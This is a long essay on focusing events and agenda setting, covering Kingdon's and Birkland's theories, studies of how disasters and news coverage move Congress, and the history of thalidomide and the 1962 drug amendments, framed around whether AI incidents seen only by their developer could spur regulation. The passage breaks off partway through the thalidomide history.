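# Focusing Events, Public Visibility and Safety Regulation: From Thalidomide to Confined AI Incidents

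## What a focusing event is and how it can lead to a law

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that policymakers and the public learn of at nearly the same time and that draws attention to a problem. Common examples are oil spills, plane crashes, earthquakes and reactor accidents. Political scientists use the term in studying agenda setting, the process by which governments come to work on some problems and not others. An agenda here is the limited set of problems that an institution or the public is paying attention to. Legislatures have far more problems than they have time to address. A hazard that specialists have understood for years may therefore never come up for a vote, but a disaster can put it on the agenda within days.

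Scholars developed the idea of a focusing event by studying hazards whose effects anyone could see. But an AI system can fail entirely inside the company that built it, and outsiders may learn of the failure late or never. Writers on AI risk often expect a "warning shot", a harmful but limited event that would persuade people of a larger danger. If only the developer knows of the event, whether it can do that depends on what publicity contributes to lawmaking, which political scientists have studied for some forty years.

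### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event." In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 2013), first published in 1984, he drew on interviews with people who worked on health care and transportation policy to explain why some issues advance in the American federal government while others stall.

Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think government should fix. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft, criticise and revise, often long before any politician asks for them. The politics stream includes election results, pressure from interest groups and what elected officials take to be the national mood. The streams are largely independent. A well-drafted bill can sit unused because only a small circle sees a problem, and the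 party in power may not want to address a problem even when it is acute. Kingdon adapted this model from an older "garbage can" model of organisations. Signé (2026) explains in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that, in the older model, problems, solutions and participants exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways.

A new law becomes possible when someone joins a problem, a policy proposal and favorable political conditions. Kingdon called the short period in which this can happen a policy window. A policy entrepreneur is the person who promotes a proposal and ties it to a problem when the window opens. This person may be a lobbyist, a legislator or an academic unknown to the public.

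Officials learn of problems partly from indicators, such as crime or unemployment rates, and partly from feedback on existing programmes. Kingdon thought these signals often failed to move officials until something added a push, which he called a focusing event. It could be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. His example of a symbol was the CT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine.

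Kingdon argues that even a disaster needs something to accompany it, such as an existing worry that it strengthens, or a similar event so recent that nobody can dismiss either as a fluke. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019) recounts an example from Kingdon's own interviews. Every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, the year a DC-10 crashed in Chicago, a few months after an airliner and a small plane had collided over San Diego.

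### Birkland's narrower definition

Kingdon's notion is hard to test, because almost anything that comes before a burst of attention can count as the push. In *After Disaster*, a comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland (1997) replaced it with a definition that researchers can apply to an event without first looking at what followed. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or a sign that harm is possible. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or "community of interest", and policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously". Birkland calls these events "potential" because an event can have all of these features without changing the agenda.

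A disaster, unlike a trend, is sudden. An earthquake gives no warning and a hurricane gives a few days, so nobody can prepare a political response in advance. Suddenness commands attention, but it also gives the people responsible for a hazard a defence. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, observe in *During Disaster* (2021) that these people can claim nobody could have foreseen the event, and so attribute it to chance rather than human failing.

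Rarity matters because people get used to events that keep happening. Birkland has since suggested that events of one type may stop working as focusing events if they become frequent, even when each is as bad as the last.

The harm can be a possible future one, so an accident that killed nobody meets the definition if it shows that the next one might. Such near misses are harder for advocates to use, because they have to persuade others of the harm before they can argue about the remedy.

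Aviation produces focusing events and road traffic mostly does not, because aviation deaths are concentrated. Flying is statistically safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people in one place on one day, while deaths from car accidents are spread across many places and days. Harm may also be concentrated in a "community of interest" rather than a place, such as the patients who took one drug or the customers of one firm, provided that the victims can recognise themselves as a group.

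### Why it matters that everyone learns at once

The last criterion bears most directly on confined incidents, and Birkland's reason for it concerns who describes the problem first. Most areas of policy have a policy community, the officials, firms, experts and groups who routinely deal with the subject. Its members usually hear of trouble before anyone else, for example when an inspector files a report or an engineer telephones the regulator. By the time a newspaper covers the matter, if one ever does, the firm and the agency have had time to agree on what happened, how serious it was and what they are already doing about it. When everyone learns of an event on the same day, the firm and the agency lose that head start, and the firm must explain itself while its critics are already on television.

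A visible disaster also helps groups that want change, because the news media distribute pictures that campaigners can point to. A campaign about an invisible risk has to create its own symbols and persuade people to care about them. Birkland attributes part of the influence of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 to live broadcasts of oil on an Alaskan shore, and doubts that the same spill would have had the same effect twenty years earlier, when such pictures were harder to transmit. This comparison is conjecture, but it illustrates how the same physical damage could have different political effects depending on how quickly and vividly people saw it.

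The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful test of Birkland's criteria because officials knew about it before the public did. DeLeo and colleagues went through the criteria one at a time and found that the pandemic clearly met only the one about harm. It was rare but not sudden, it was global, and officials and the public did not learn of it at the same time. Chinese health officials reported a cluster of respiratory infections on December 31, 2019, the *New York Times* first carried the story on January 6, and the American disease-control agency activated its incident management structure on January 7. Those dates span only about a week, but heavy coverage did not begin, and most Americans did not start to worry, until February and March, when American health agencies had been at work since early January.

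Yet the pandemic took over the agenda. In the paper's comparison of outbreaks since 1995, it had a larger effect on both the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* than SARS, Ebola or either of two influenza strains, and by mid-August 2020 Congress had passed eleven laws in response. So an event can move Congress without simultaneous knowledge if the harm keeps growing until it touches nearly every household, because the public finds out anyway. Prevention is what matters for safety regulation, but according to the paper, the eleven laws dealt with the damage then under way, through testing, loans and relief payments, and did not change institutions to prevent another pandemic.

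### From the event to the statute

Between a disaster and a law lie several steps, each of which depends on people who may not act.

The first step from an event to a law is news coverage. Journalists reliably report events with vivid images and victims with whom an audience can sympathise. An event without pictures or identifiable victims may get a single story, and a larger event in the same week can displace it. Legislators also don't take up everything that gets public attention. Signé describes research by Schiff (2024), which found that American policymakers' attention followed public attention on social media when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics, although policymakers were themselves becoming more interested in the ethics debate.

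Advocates then have to use the coverage. They present the disaster as evidence that existing policy failed, and usually add that their own proposal would have prevented it or limited the damage. They need to be organised before the event, since a group that still has to find members, money and expertise will probably act too late. Signé, summarising Birkland's findings, writes that an event's effect depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise, whether the public is already interested in the subject, and whether the causes and harms are clear. Industry meanwhile tries to limit the debate. After a spill, for example, oil companies prefer to discuss oil spills in general rather than the one in the news.

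If the advocates succeed, the issue moves from specialists to general politics, most visibly in congressional hearings. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones have given the best-known account of why this shift is so disruptive. They started from the observation that most policies stay nearly the same for decades and then change abruptly, which Kingdon's streams explain poorly. Their explanation is the policy monopoly, a stable arrangement in which a closed policy community controls how people understand an issue and which institutions may decide it. Low attention protects the monopoly. When attention rises, it is usually critical, and the criticism gives other committees, agencies and courts a reason to claim some authority over the issue. Each new participant brings its own definition of the problem, which attracts more criticism, until the old community can no longer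 settle the issue on its own. Advocates can speed this up by "venue shopping", which means taking the issue to the forum most likely to be sympathetic.

Civilian nuclear power is Baumgartner and Jones's leading example. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had a mandate to promote the technology, once ran the field with a single joint committee of Congress. The public associated nuclear power with cheap and abundant energy. By the mid-1970s many people thought it was dangerous, several congressional committees had claimed jurisdiction, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been set up to regulate the technology rather than promote it. Baumgartner and Jones date the collapse of the old arrangement to 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The case supports their theory, but it also shows how a focusing event can get too much credit, since anyone who looked only at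 the accident and the industry's later decline would attribute to the accident a change that had largely happened already.

Congress may also stop at hearings, where members can question an executive in public without having to do more. To go further they need a proposal, and because they have too little time to develop a new one, they use one that already exists. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act before any commission had studied how the attacks succeeded. Birkland notes that conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. A focusing event can therefore fail to produce a law because no proposal is ready, or it can lead to a law that fits the event badly.

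School shootings show how the powers of an institution narrow the choice further. After the Columbine High School shooting of 1999, Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that journalists and members of Congress offered much the same wide range of causes, from the availability of guns to video games, lax parenting and underfunded prevention programmes. Congress enacted harsher criminal penalties and funding for school security and violence prevention. It cannot easily regulate the content of entertainment, it does not run schools, and the gun lobby had blocked gun control. Those limits determined the content of the law more than any finding about why the shooting happened.

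A proposal on the agenda still has to pass, so later scholars have split Kingdon's single window in two. Signé describes a model by Herweg and co-authors in which an "agenda window" joins a problem to a proposal, and a separate "decision window" settles whether the proposal becomes law. In the second window, party numbers and veto powers matter more than public alarm. In a revision by Øvald (2024), the first window often produces only a commitment to act, and a different set of people, skilled at building coalitions, must then bargain over its content. A government may thus sincerely promise action in the week of a disaster and still have no law two years later.

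Agency rules are a shorter route than a new statute, because a regulator that already has legal authority over a hazard can tighten its requirements without waiting for the legislature. In a new field, the legislature may not have created an agency or given one that authority.

### How attention fades

All of these steps must happen within a limited time. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American public attention seldom stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem remains serious and unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

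In the "pre-problem" stage a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but few others notice it. Downs thought objective conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public takes an interest. In the second stage, "alarmed discovery", the public notices the problem, often after a dramatic event, and is cheerfully confident that society can solve it quickly. In the third stage people learn that a solution would be expensive and that the problem arises from arrangements that benefit many of them. Smog, for example, comes from cars, which millions of people like driving. In the fourth stage interest declines as some people grow discouraged, others avoid a subject that threatens them, and others get bored. A newer issue, itself at the stage of alarmed discovery, takes over. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention.

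Downs thought only some problems were likely to go through the cycle. These problems hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting for long. A technological hazard that harms few people and comes from popular products fits this description closely.

On his account, advocates of regulation must get a proposal adopted while people are still alarmed, so opponents need only delay it until the discussion turns to costs. Birkland gives the National Rifle Association as an example. After a shooting, the association and its allies object to acting in haste and say it is wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain.

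But Downs observed that any agencies and programmes governments set up during the short period of intense interest almost always persist after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was still operating after poverty had faded as a national issue, though with far less money than the problem required. He argued from examples and did not measure the pattern. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) later tested his argument and supports the part about institutions. It found that organisational activity in government peaked either during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. For a safety regulator, this timing may be the most valuable thing a disaster provides, because an agency created while the public is alarmed can keep writing rules after interest fades.

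### Birkland's second thoughts

Birkland's early work rested on a fairly mechanical picture in which an event occurs, people investigate it, the investigation narrows the dispute over causes, and policymakers correct what failed. In the 2019 paper, which he presented as work in progress, he calls that picture "at best incomplete". He still wants to limit the term "focusing event" to sudden, harmful events with a definite time and place, excluding the symbols and personal experiences that Kingdon counted. But he no longer assumes that such events make problems clearer.

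Birkland's main evidence is September 11. The hijackers carried simple weapons through airport checkpoints and broke into cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress addressed both screening and doors, but the debate over aviation security spread beyond these causes to a long list of older concerns, including better bomb detection and controls on airport employees. Few of the ideas were new. The attacks gave every specialist with an unadopted proposal an occasion to bring it forward. Birkland concludes that an event widens debate before the debate narrows, because explanations multiply in the first days and most are later ruled out by cost, constitutional limits and political feasibility.

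Birkland also argues that some ambiguity about an event helps a bill pass. If the event made the cause indisputable, people with interests at stake would know exactly what they stood to lose and would resist harder. While its meaning remains open, groups that want different things can support the same bill. The argument is plausible, but Birkland offers only a tentative example, the mass shootings after which American gun law has hardly changed. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that clear causes and harms make an event more influential. Perhaps clarity about the harm helps get a problem onto the agenda and vagueness about the remedy helps a bill pass, but his paper does not test this.

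The revised claim is that focusing events can break a deadlock or accelerate a trend already under way, but "do not by themselves create new politics and policies". On this view, anyone trying to predict a disaster's effect should first ask whether a bill was already stuck, who was blocking it, and whether an organised group was ready to push for change.

Even with that information, prediction is weak. Birkland calls his theory "entirely retrodictive" because an event's focal power can be judged only by what followed. He looked at the two years after an event, though he allows that some effects come and go faster and others take much longer. He also concedes that scholars tend to study fields prone to disaster, so they may be choosing cases partly by the outcome they hope to explain. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite indicates that single events tend not to open policy windows, which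 open as experience with a problem accumulates. By the two-year convention, nobody could determine the focal power of an event in the summer of 2026 until the summer of 2028.

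## How far disasters and news coverage move Congress: the measurements

Even if nobody can predict which disasters will matter, researchers have counted the testimony, hearings and votes in Congress that followed past ones. Others have made similar counts for state legislatures and foreign aid. Hearings and new bills regularly follow disasters and heavy news coverage, but effects on how legislators vote, or on whether a stricter law passes, are much harder to find.

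### Testimony and hearings

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland studied testimony to congressional committees on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power. He coded what witnesses talked about and whether they supported or criticised existing policy. He found that a disaster could change the main subject of testimony and bring new groups before Congress, depending on who already worked in the field. Few citizens' groups came forward after earthquakes and hurricanes, so officials and technical experts continued to give most of the testimony.

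Oil spills and nuclear accidents both involve an industry people can blame, but their effects differed. The *Exxon Valdez* spill caused visible damage that environmental groups could point to and the oil industry could not deny. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already entrenched before the accident at Three Mile Island, which left no comparable visible damage. Opponents could call it a near catastrophe, and supporters could reply that the safety systems had worked. Testimony is an imperfect measure of opinion because committee chairs choose the witnesses, but it shows whom Congress was willing to hear.

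Counts of hearings show how quickly Congress's attention to disasters rises and falls. Kahn (2007) counted House and Senate hearings by subject from 1969 to 1998. Hearings on nuclear accidents jumped in 1979, the year of Three Mile Island, and again in 1986, the year of Chernobyl. Interest in any one disaster then dropped steeply. He counted 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in hearings of the 96th Congress (1979–1980) and only three in the 100th, eight years later. *New York Times* coverage of the disasters he studied had also fallen to nothing three years after each event. These figures fit Downs's account of fading interest, and they suggest that advocates have at most one or two Congresses in which legislators are still talking about a disaster.

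### How representatives voted after five disasters

Holding a hearing doesn't commit members of Congress to anything, so Kahn also looked at votes. He chose five disasters that had received extensive coverage: the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, Three Mile Island, the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He took the votes from the scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that each year picks the most important environmental votes in Congress and identifies the pro-environment side of each. This gave him 380 House votes between 1973 and 2002, 15 of them on bills tied to one of the five disasters.

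His regression estimates the probability that a representative votes for the environmental side on a given bill, controlling for the member's usual record, the member's general ideology, and anything that affected all environmental votes that year. It therefore compares a member's votes on disaster bills with the same member's votes on other environmental bills in the same year. If disasters push legislators towards regulation, members should vote for the environmental side more often on disaster bills.

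Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the disaster bills. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote, compared with an average absence rate of 9.8 percent. Kahn suspected that some members who opposed regulation did not want their opposition recorded while voters were watching.

He suggested that green votes dropped because committed environmentalists respond to a disaster by proposing more ambitious bills than they otherwise would, which moderates find harder to support. He had no direct measure of how strict a bill was, so he used the sponsor's voting record as a stand-in. The average sponsor of an ordinary environmental bill had voted green 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for the average sponsor of a disaster bill. That gap has a standard error of about eight points, which leaves it just short of the usual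 threshold for statistical significance. A second test also supports his explanation. In the years for which he knew the sponsors, the drop in green votes was 3.3 points, and it shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.7 points once he took the sponsor's record into account.

If Kahn is right about the sponsors, the disasters did not turn representatives against regulation, but the adjusted figure still gives no sign that they won anyone over. His comparison of two House votes on nuclear liability also suggests that the disasters did not build support for regulation. In 1975 the House rejected a proposal to remove the limit on what the industry would pay after an accident. In 1987, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, it voted on raising the limit. Among members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting greater liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way. The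 proposals differed, so some members may have had other reasons to switch.

The effects of individual disasters also differed widely from the average. Representatives were 15.1 points more likely to vote green on bills related to Love Canal, and 27 points less likely on bills related to Chernobyl. The Love Canal result fits poorly with a theory built around sudden events, since the waste there had been in the ground for decades. But it resembled a hazard that many Americans could find near their homes. Superfund, which Congress created in 1980 to clean up abandoned waste sites, became by far the largest of the regulatory programmes that followed the five disasters, and had cost about $30 billion by 2000. Kahn attributes its size to the number of sites and the lack of owners the government could hold responsible. Where a few identifiable firms caused the danger, Congress could rely on fines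 and liability, and the resulting programmes stayed small.

Kahn also examined campaign contributions, which he could trace for roughly half of representatives. He estimated that a member with no corporate contributions was 5.7 points more likely to cast a pro-environment vote on a disaster bill than on other environmental bills. Each additional ten percentage points in the corporate share of contributions lowered the likelihood by 7.5 points. Contributions may partly reflect how a member was already inclined to vote, so this is weak evidence that the money changed anyone's mind. The estimates do suggest that a disaster moves the legislators with the fewest ties to industry, who are probably the easiest to move anyway.

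Kahn's method may understate the effect of disasters, because the League's scorecard normally leaves out votes on which nearly everyone agrees. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the House held eight votes on oil-spill legislation in a single day, most of them close, and then passed the bill by 375 to 5. A disaster that produces a consensus will hardly show up in these data, which mostly record disputes over how far a bill should go. And with only fifteen disaster bills, a few unusual ones can shift the result. Kahn's study is good evidence that disasters do not reliably win the contested votes, but much weaker evidence about whether Congress would have taken up the bills without the disasters.

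### When coverage becomes a media storm

News coverage links distant accidents to legislators' schedules, and political scientists have measured that link. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) compared 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings held between 1996 and 2006. They sorted both into 16 domestic topics and tested whether a topic's share of the front page over three months predicted its share of hearings in the following month.

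They were especially interested in media storms, which they defined as occurring when coverage of a subject rose by at least 150 percent from one week to the next, filled at least a fifth of the front page and lasted at least a week. Sixty-one domestic storms occurred in eleven years, including those over the Columbine shooting and Hurricane Katrina. The researchers expected Congress to ignore small increases in coverage, because committees can hold only so many hearings. They expected it to overreact once coverage passed a threshold, because members don't want to be the last to take up a subject that their colleagues are rushing to address.

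Outside a storm, one additional percentage point of front-page coverage was associated with a 0.26-point increase in a topic's share of hearings. The increase was 0.39 points with one recent storm and 0.52 with two. When the researchers analysed storm and non-storm periods separately, the contrast was larger, but it was less certain because storms are rare.

The bonus for media storms is smaller than these figures suggest. In the same model, a storm lowers the predicted share of hearings by 2.4 points if coverage stays the same. The stronger effect of coverage during a storm makes up for this only once a topic averages about 18 percent of the front page over three months, compared with a normal average of about 3 percent. A storm that passes in a week or two would usually fall well short of that. Coverage brings hearings, but these estimates give little reason to think that a short burst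 brings more of them than the same number of stories spread over a season. The model explains only about 5 percent of the variation in hearings within each topic, so most of that variation comes from other sources.

Walgrave and colleagues controlled for Gallup's monthly survey of what Americans consider the country's most important problem, and it had no significant effect on hearings. Legislators may therefore respond to a newspaper's front page without waiting for public opinion to change.

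These findings do not prove that publicity causes hearings. Hearings also make news, and statistical tests found influence in both directions, though news affected hearings more than hearings affected news. A more basic problem is that serious events attract both reporters and legislators. Congress would hold hearings on a hurricane that flooded a city even if no newspaper had covered it. Walgrave and colleagues do not claim that the media have an independent effect, and they treat coverage as one way politicians learn about the world.

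### Separating publicity from harm

To isolate the effect of publicity, a researcher would need to compare two equally bad disasters, only one of which reached the public. Harm and publicity may also have opposite effects on prevention. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a climate disaster makes people more aware of the danger but also destroys output and forces the government to pay for rebuilding, which leaves less money for prevention. The paper contains no measurements, but its model gives a reason not to use a disaster's size as a proxy for the attention it receives.

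Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* describes a nearly ideal comparison. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. American television networks ignored it and covered a shooting that happened the same day, in which a student wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after Columbine. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had reported a storm that killed 250 people in India. The American ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster two days later, which released relief money, but he made no such declaration for the 1999 storm.

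Two storms could differ by chance, so Eisensee and Strömberg extended the comparison to 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. They looked for factors that would push a disaster off the evening news but were unrelated to its severity. They used the Olympic Games and what they called news pressure, the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. If relief falls during the Olympics or when news pressure is high, the likely reason is that fewer people heard about the disaster.

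During the Olympics, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and about 6 points less likely to receive American relief. These effects are substantial because the networks covered only about 10 percent of the disasters and the government gave relief to only about 19 percent. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the Games that had caused political controversy and might have distracted officials.

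Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that news coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a wide margin of error, for borderline disasters that made the news only if little else was happening. They put the average effect across all disasters at no more than about 16 points. Coverage made no difference to the largest disasters, which were certain to get relief, or to many small ones, which were certain not to.

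This is the best evidence that publicity has an effect separate from harm, but it concerns an easy decision. An ambassador could declare a disaster without a vote, and for most of the period the declaration let the mission spend up to $25,000 immediately, with more to follow if the aid agency agreed. No industry opposed the payment. A safety law has to get past committees, firms and both chambers, so the same publicity would probably achieve far less. The researchers also don't know why coverage worked. Voters may have pressed for action, or officials may have wanted good publicity or taken a news story as a sign that Americans cared.

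### Mass shootings and the direction of new laws

Gun policy is more like safety regulation, because organised groups fight over it and a mass shooting does not settle what the law should say. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 enacted laws from all fifty American states between 1990 and 2014. It compares states before and after a mass shooting with states that had not had one. Since nobody can foresee where a mass shooting will happen, differences that appear afterwards are probably due to the shooting.

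A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills in the state where it happened by about 15 percent over the following year, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3 percent. Mass shootings account for only about 0.13 percent of American gun deaths, but per death they had a much larger effect on the number of bills than other gun homicides.

In states with Republican legislatures, the number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws tightening restrictions or on laws enacted by Democratic legislatures. The shootings drew attention to guns, and Republican legislatures used that attention to pass laws they already wanted.

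The finding about stricter laws is weaker than the one about bills. Luca and colleagues paid people to read summaries of the laws and classify them as tightening or loosening, and two readers of the same summary agreed only about half the time. After leaving out the disputed and neutral cases, the researchers were left with 37 percent of the enacted laws, so they could have missed a modest increase in stricter ones. Their design also removes any response that all states shared, so it would miss the effect of a shooting that changed the national debate. The researchers found more bills after shootings that received more coverage, but this is only a correlation. Deadlier shootings get more coverage, and legislators may be responding to the deaths.

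Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, examined state legislators' positions on firearm policy and found no measurable change after mass shootings. This is consistent with the 15 percent increase in bills, because a legislator who has long wanted to change the gun laws can introduce another bill after a shooting without persuading any colleagues. Kahn's green sponsors seem to have behaved similarly. In both fields, disasters prompted already committed legislators to act but did not change most other legislators' positions.

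Opponents of a new law can also use a disaster to promote their views. DeLeo and colleagues note that after school shootings, advocates on each side try to dominate the debate with their own account of the problem, leaving less room for their rivals. More attention can then prolong the debate without producing a new law.

### Whether people become numb to disasters

The studies described so far mostly use data from before 2015, and the public may now respond to disasters differently. The 2026 paper *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes, six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after it. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and was still lower afterwards.

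The paper attributes the "numbing" not to people tiring of similar disasters but to political polarisation and the pandemic's flood of information and misinformation, which made it harder to draw the public's attention to an event and explain what it means. Eighteen hurricanes are also a small sample. Hurricanes vary greatly in strength and in how many people live in their path, so a few very destructive ones in the earliest group could account for much of the decline. A fall in searches, which measure curiosity, also need not mean a fall in hearings, because Walgrave and colleagues found that hearings followed front-page coverage even when public concern did not.

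Other evidence is against fatigue, at least over short periods. Eisensee and Strömberg checked whether news editors grew bored when one disaster followed another. They found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Two disasters close together may well reinforce each other, like Kingdon's air crashes, while a steady series over many years becomes routine, as Birkland suspects. Nobody has measured when disasters stop reinforcing each other and become routine.

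### Events that never enter the data

All of these studies are limited to events that somebody recorded, which matters greatly for hidden failures because publicity often determines what gets recorded.

Kahn deliberately picked five disasters that had become national news, and he did not try to explain why they had. He mentions a chemical spill at Basel in 1986 that killed large numbers of fish in the Rhine and received relatively little coverage. Walgrave and colleagues started from the front page, so a problem that never reached it could not count as news in their analysis. Luca and colleagues checked police reports of mass shootings against press accounts and used journalists' lists to fill the gaps. This is a sensible way to avoid errors with mass shootings, which are hard to hide, but it would leave out most industrial near misses.

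The events that reach the news are not a representative sample of harmful events. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Media Coverage of Disasters*, examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme heat. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, a drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on American television. Even nearly identical events can receive very different amounts of coverage. Police kill many unarmed Black men every year, but almost none of those deaths receive coverage comparable to that of George Floyd's murder. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes how the political scientist Amber Boydstun, one of Walgrave's co-authors, began to study this disparity after Floyd's murder.

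This kind of selection makes disasters appear to influence Congress more than they do. If researchers study only the accidents that caused an uproar, they will find that hearings usually follow accidents, because the accidents that led to nothing are missing. Selection can also hide how much harm matters. Suppose an accident gets into the records if it is either very deadly or very dramatic. The less deadly accidents in the records will then tend to be the dramatic ones, and legislators may respond to them as strongly as to the deadlier ones. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the number of deaths hardly matters.

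Eisensee and Strömberg come closest to avoiding the problem, because their list of disasters did not depend on American television coverage. The networks covered about 10 percent of the disasters and the government gave relief to 19 percent, so nearly half or more of those that received relief had no network coverage. Officials could act without television because they had other sources, including their own embassies and the governments of the affected countries.

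Those disasters were little known to American viewers but not secret, since thousands of people had lived through them and somebody had reported them to an international database. If a company's AI system fails and only the company knows, the regulator has no equivalent of the embassy, and the event would not appear in any of these datasets. The studies can therefore compare widely reported events with little-noticed ones, but they have no data on how legislators respond to an event that nobody outside has heard of.

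## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. It injured thousands of children in the late 1950s and early 1960s, most of them in Europe. The United States had few known victims because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug for sale. Yet Congress rewrote American drug law in 1962, years before West Germany or Britain had a law requiring a licence for new medicines.

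The case also helps to separate the effects of publicity from those of harm. The FDA heard of the danger in November 1961, and national publications reported it early in 1962, but few Americans noticed until the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page in July. The German and British sellers had withdrawn the drug months earlier, so a sudden rise in harm cannot explain the sudden response in Washington.

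### The poisoning behind the 1938 law

The FDA could block thalidomide only because of an earlier disaster. In 1937 an American company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early anti-infective drug, by dissolving it in a toxic relative of antifreeze. The law did not require safety tests, and the company checked little beyond taste and colour. FDA historian John Swann says in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that even a basic search of the scientific literature would have revealed the danger. The medicine killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995).

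Congress already had bills to replace the outdated drug law of 1906. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937 but that Congress had stalled, and that the deaths hastened the new law. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it, which the maker of the elixir had not done.

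In their study of the 1938 Act, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) observe that scholars now routinely trace new regulatory statutes to crises or scandals. In the usual account, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public is outraged and elected officials respond. That account omits the bills that were already pending in 1937, and it would omit even more if applied to 1962.

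The 1938 Act had two weaknesses that mattered for thalidomide. An application to sell a drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. *Orphans in the Market* explains that a company could also distribute a drug freely to qualified investigators before approval, as long as the label marked it as investigational.

### Kelsey's refusal

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 under the name Contergan. Unlike older sedatives, it seemed almost impossible to overdose on, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier.

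Kelsey thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. Merrell pressed her, went to her superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, but her colleagues supported her.

In early 1961 Kelsey learned from a British medical journal that some patients on thalidomide had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve condition of the hands and feet. She then asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, although nobody had yet connected it with birth defects. Swann attributes this request largely to research Kelsey had done during the Second World War on how drugs cross the placenta.

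Later that year, Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Germany, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, independently linked thalidomide to the birth defects. Many of the affected children had hands or feet growing almost directly from the shoulders or hips. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes how Lenz sent questionnaires to the parents of such children. About a fifth of the mothers at first reported taking thalidomide, but half did when he asked about the drug by name. He told Grünenthal of his suspicion on November 15, 1961, and announced it at a medical meeting five days later. Grünenthal stopped sales in West Germany on November 26, and the British distributor followed on December 2, according to Medical News Today's *How the thalidomide scandal led to safer drugs*.

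### Little notice in America

Grünenthal told Merrell about the withdrawal on November 29, and Merrell telephoned Kelsey the next day. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, a podcast transcript that draws on two historians of the case, describes the following months. Merrell kept its application open and said it hoped the birth defects were a coincidence. It had given the drug to more than 1,200 American doctors but sent warning letters to only 37, the investigators it had listed in its application and so the only ones the FDA knew about.

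Merrell withdrew the application in early March 1962, when it also stopped selling the drug in Canada at the Canadian regulator's request. Kelsey believed nothing more needed to be done. In April she met Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had spent six weeks in Europe investigating the birth defects. Merrell had told Kelsey that the evidence was inconclusive and that Europeans had used the drug for years before any trouble appeared. But Taussig knew of an affected child born in 1959 or earlier, and knew that cases had risen quickly every year after that. She estimated that Germany might have as many as 6,000 affected babies.

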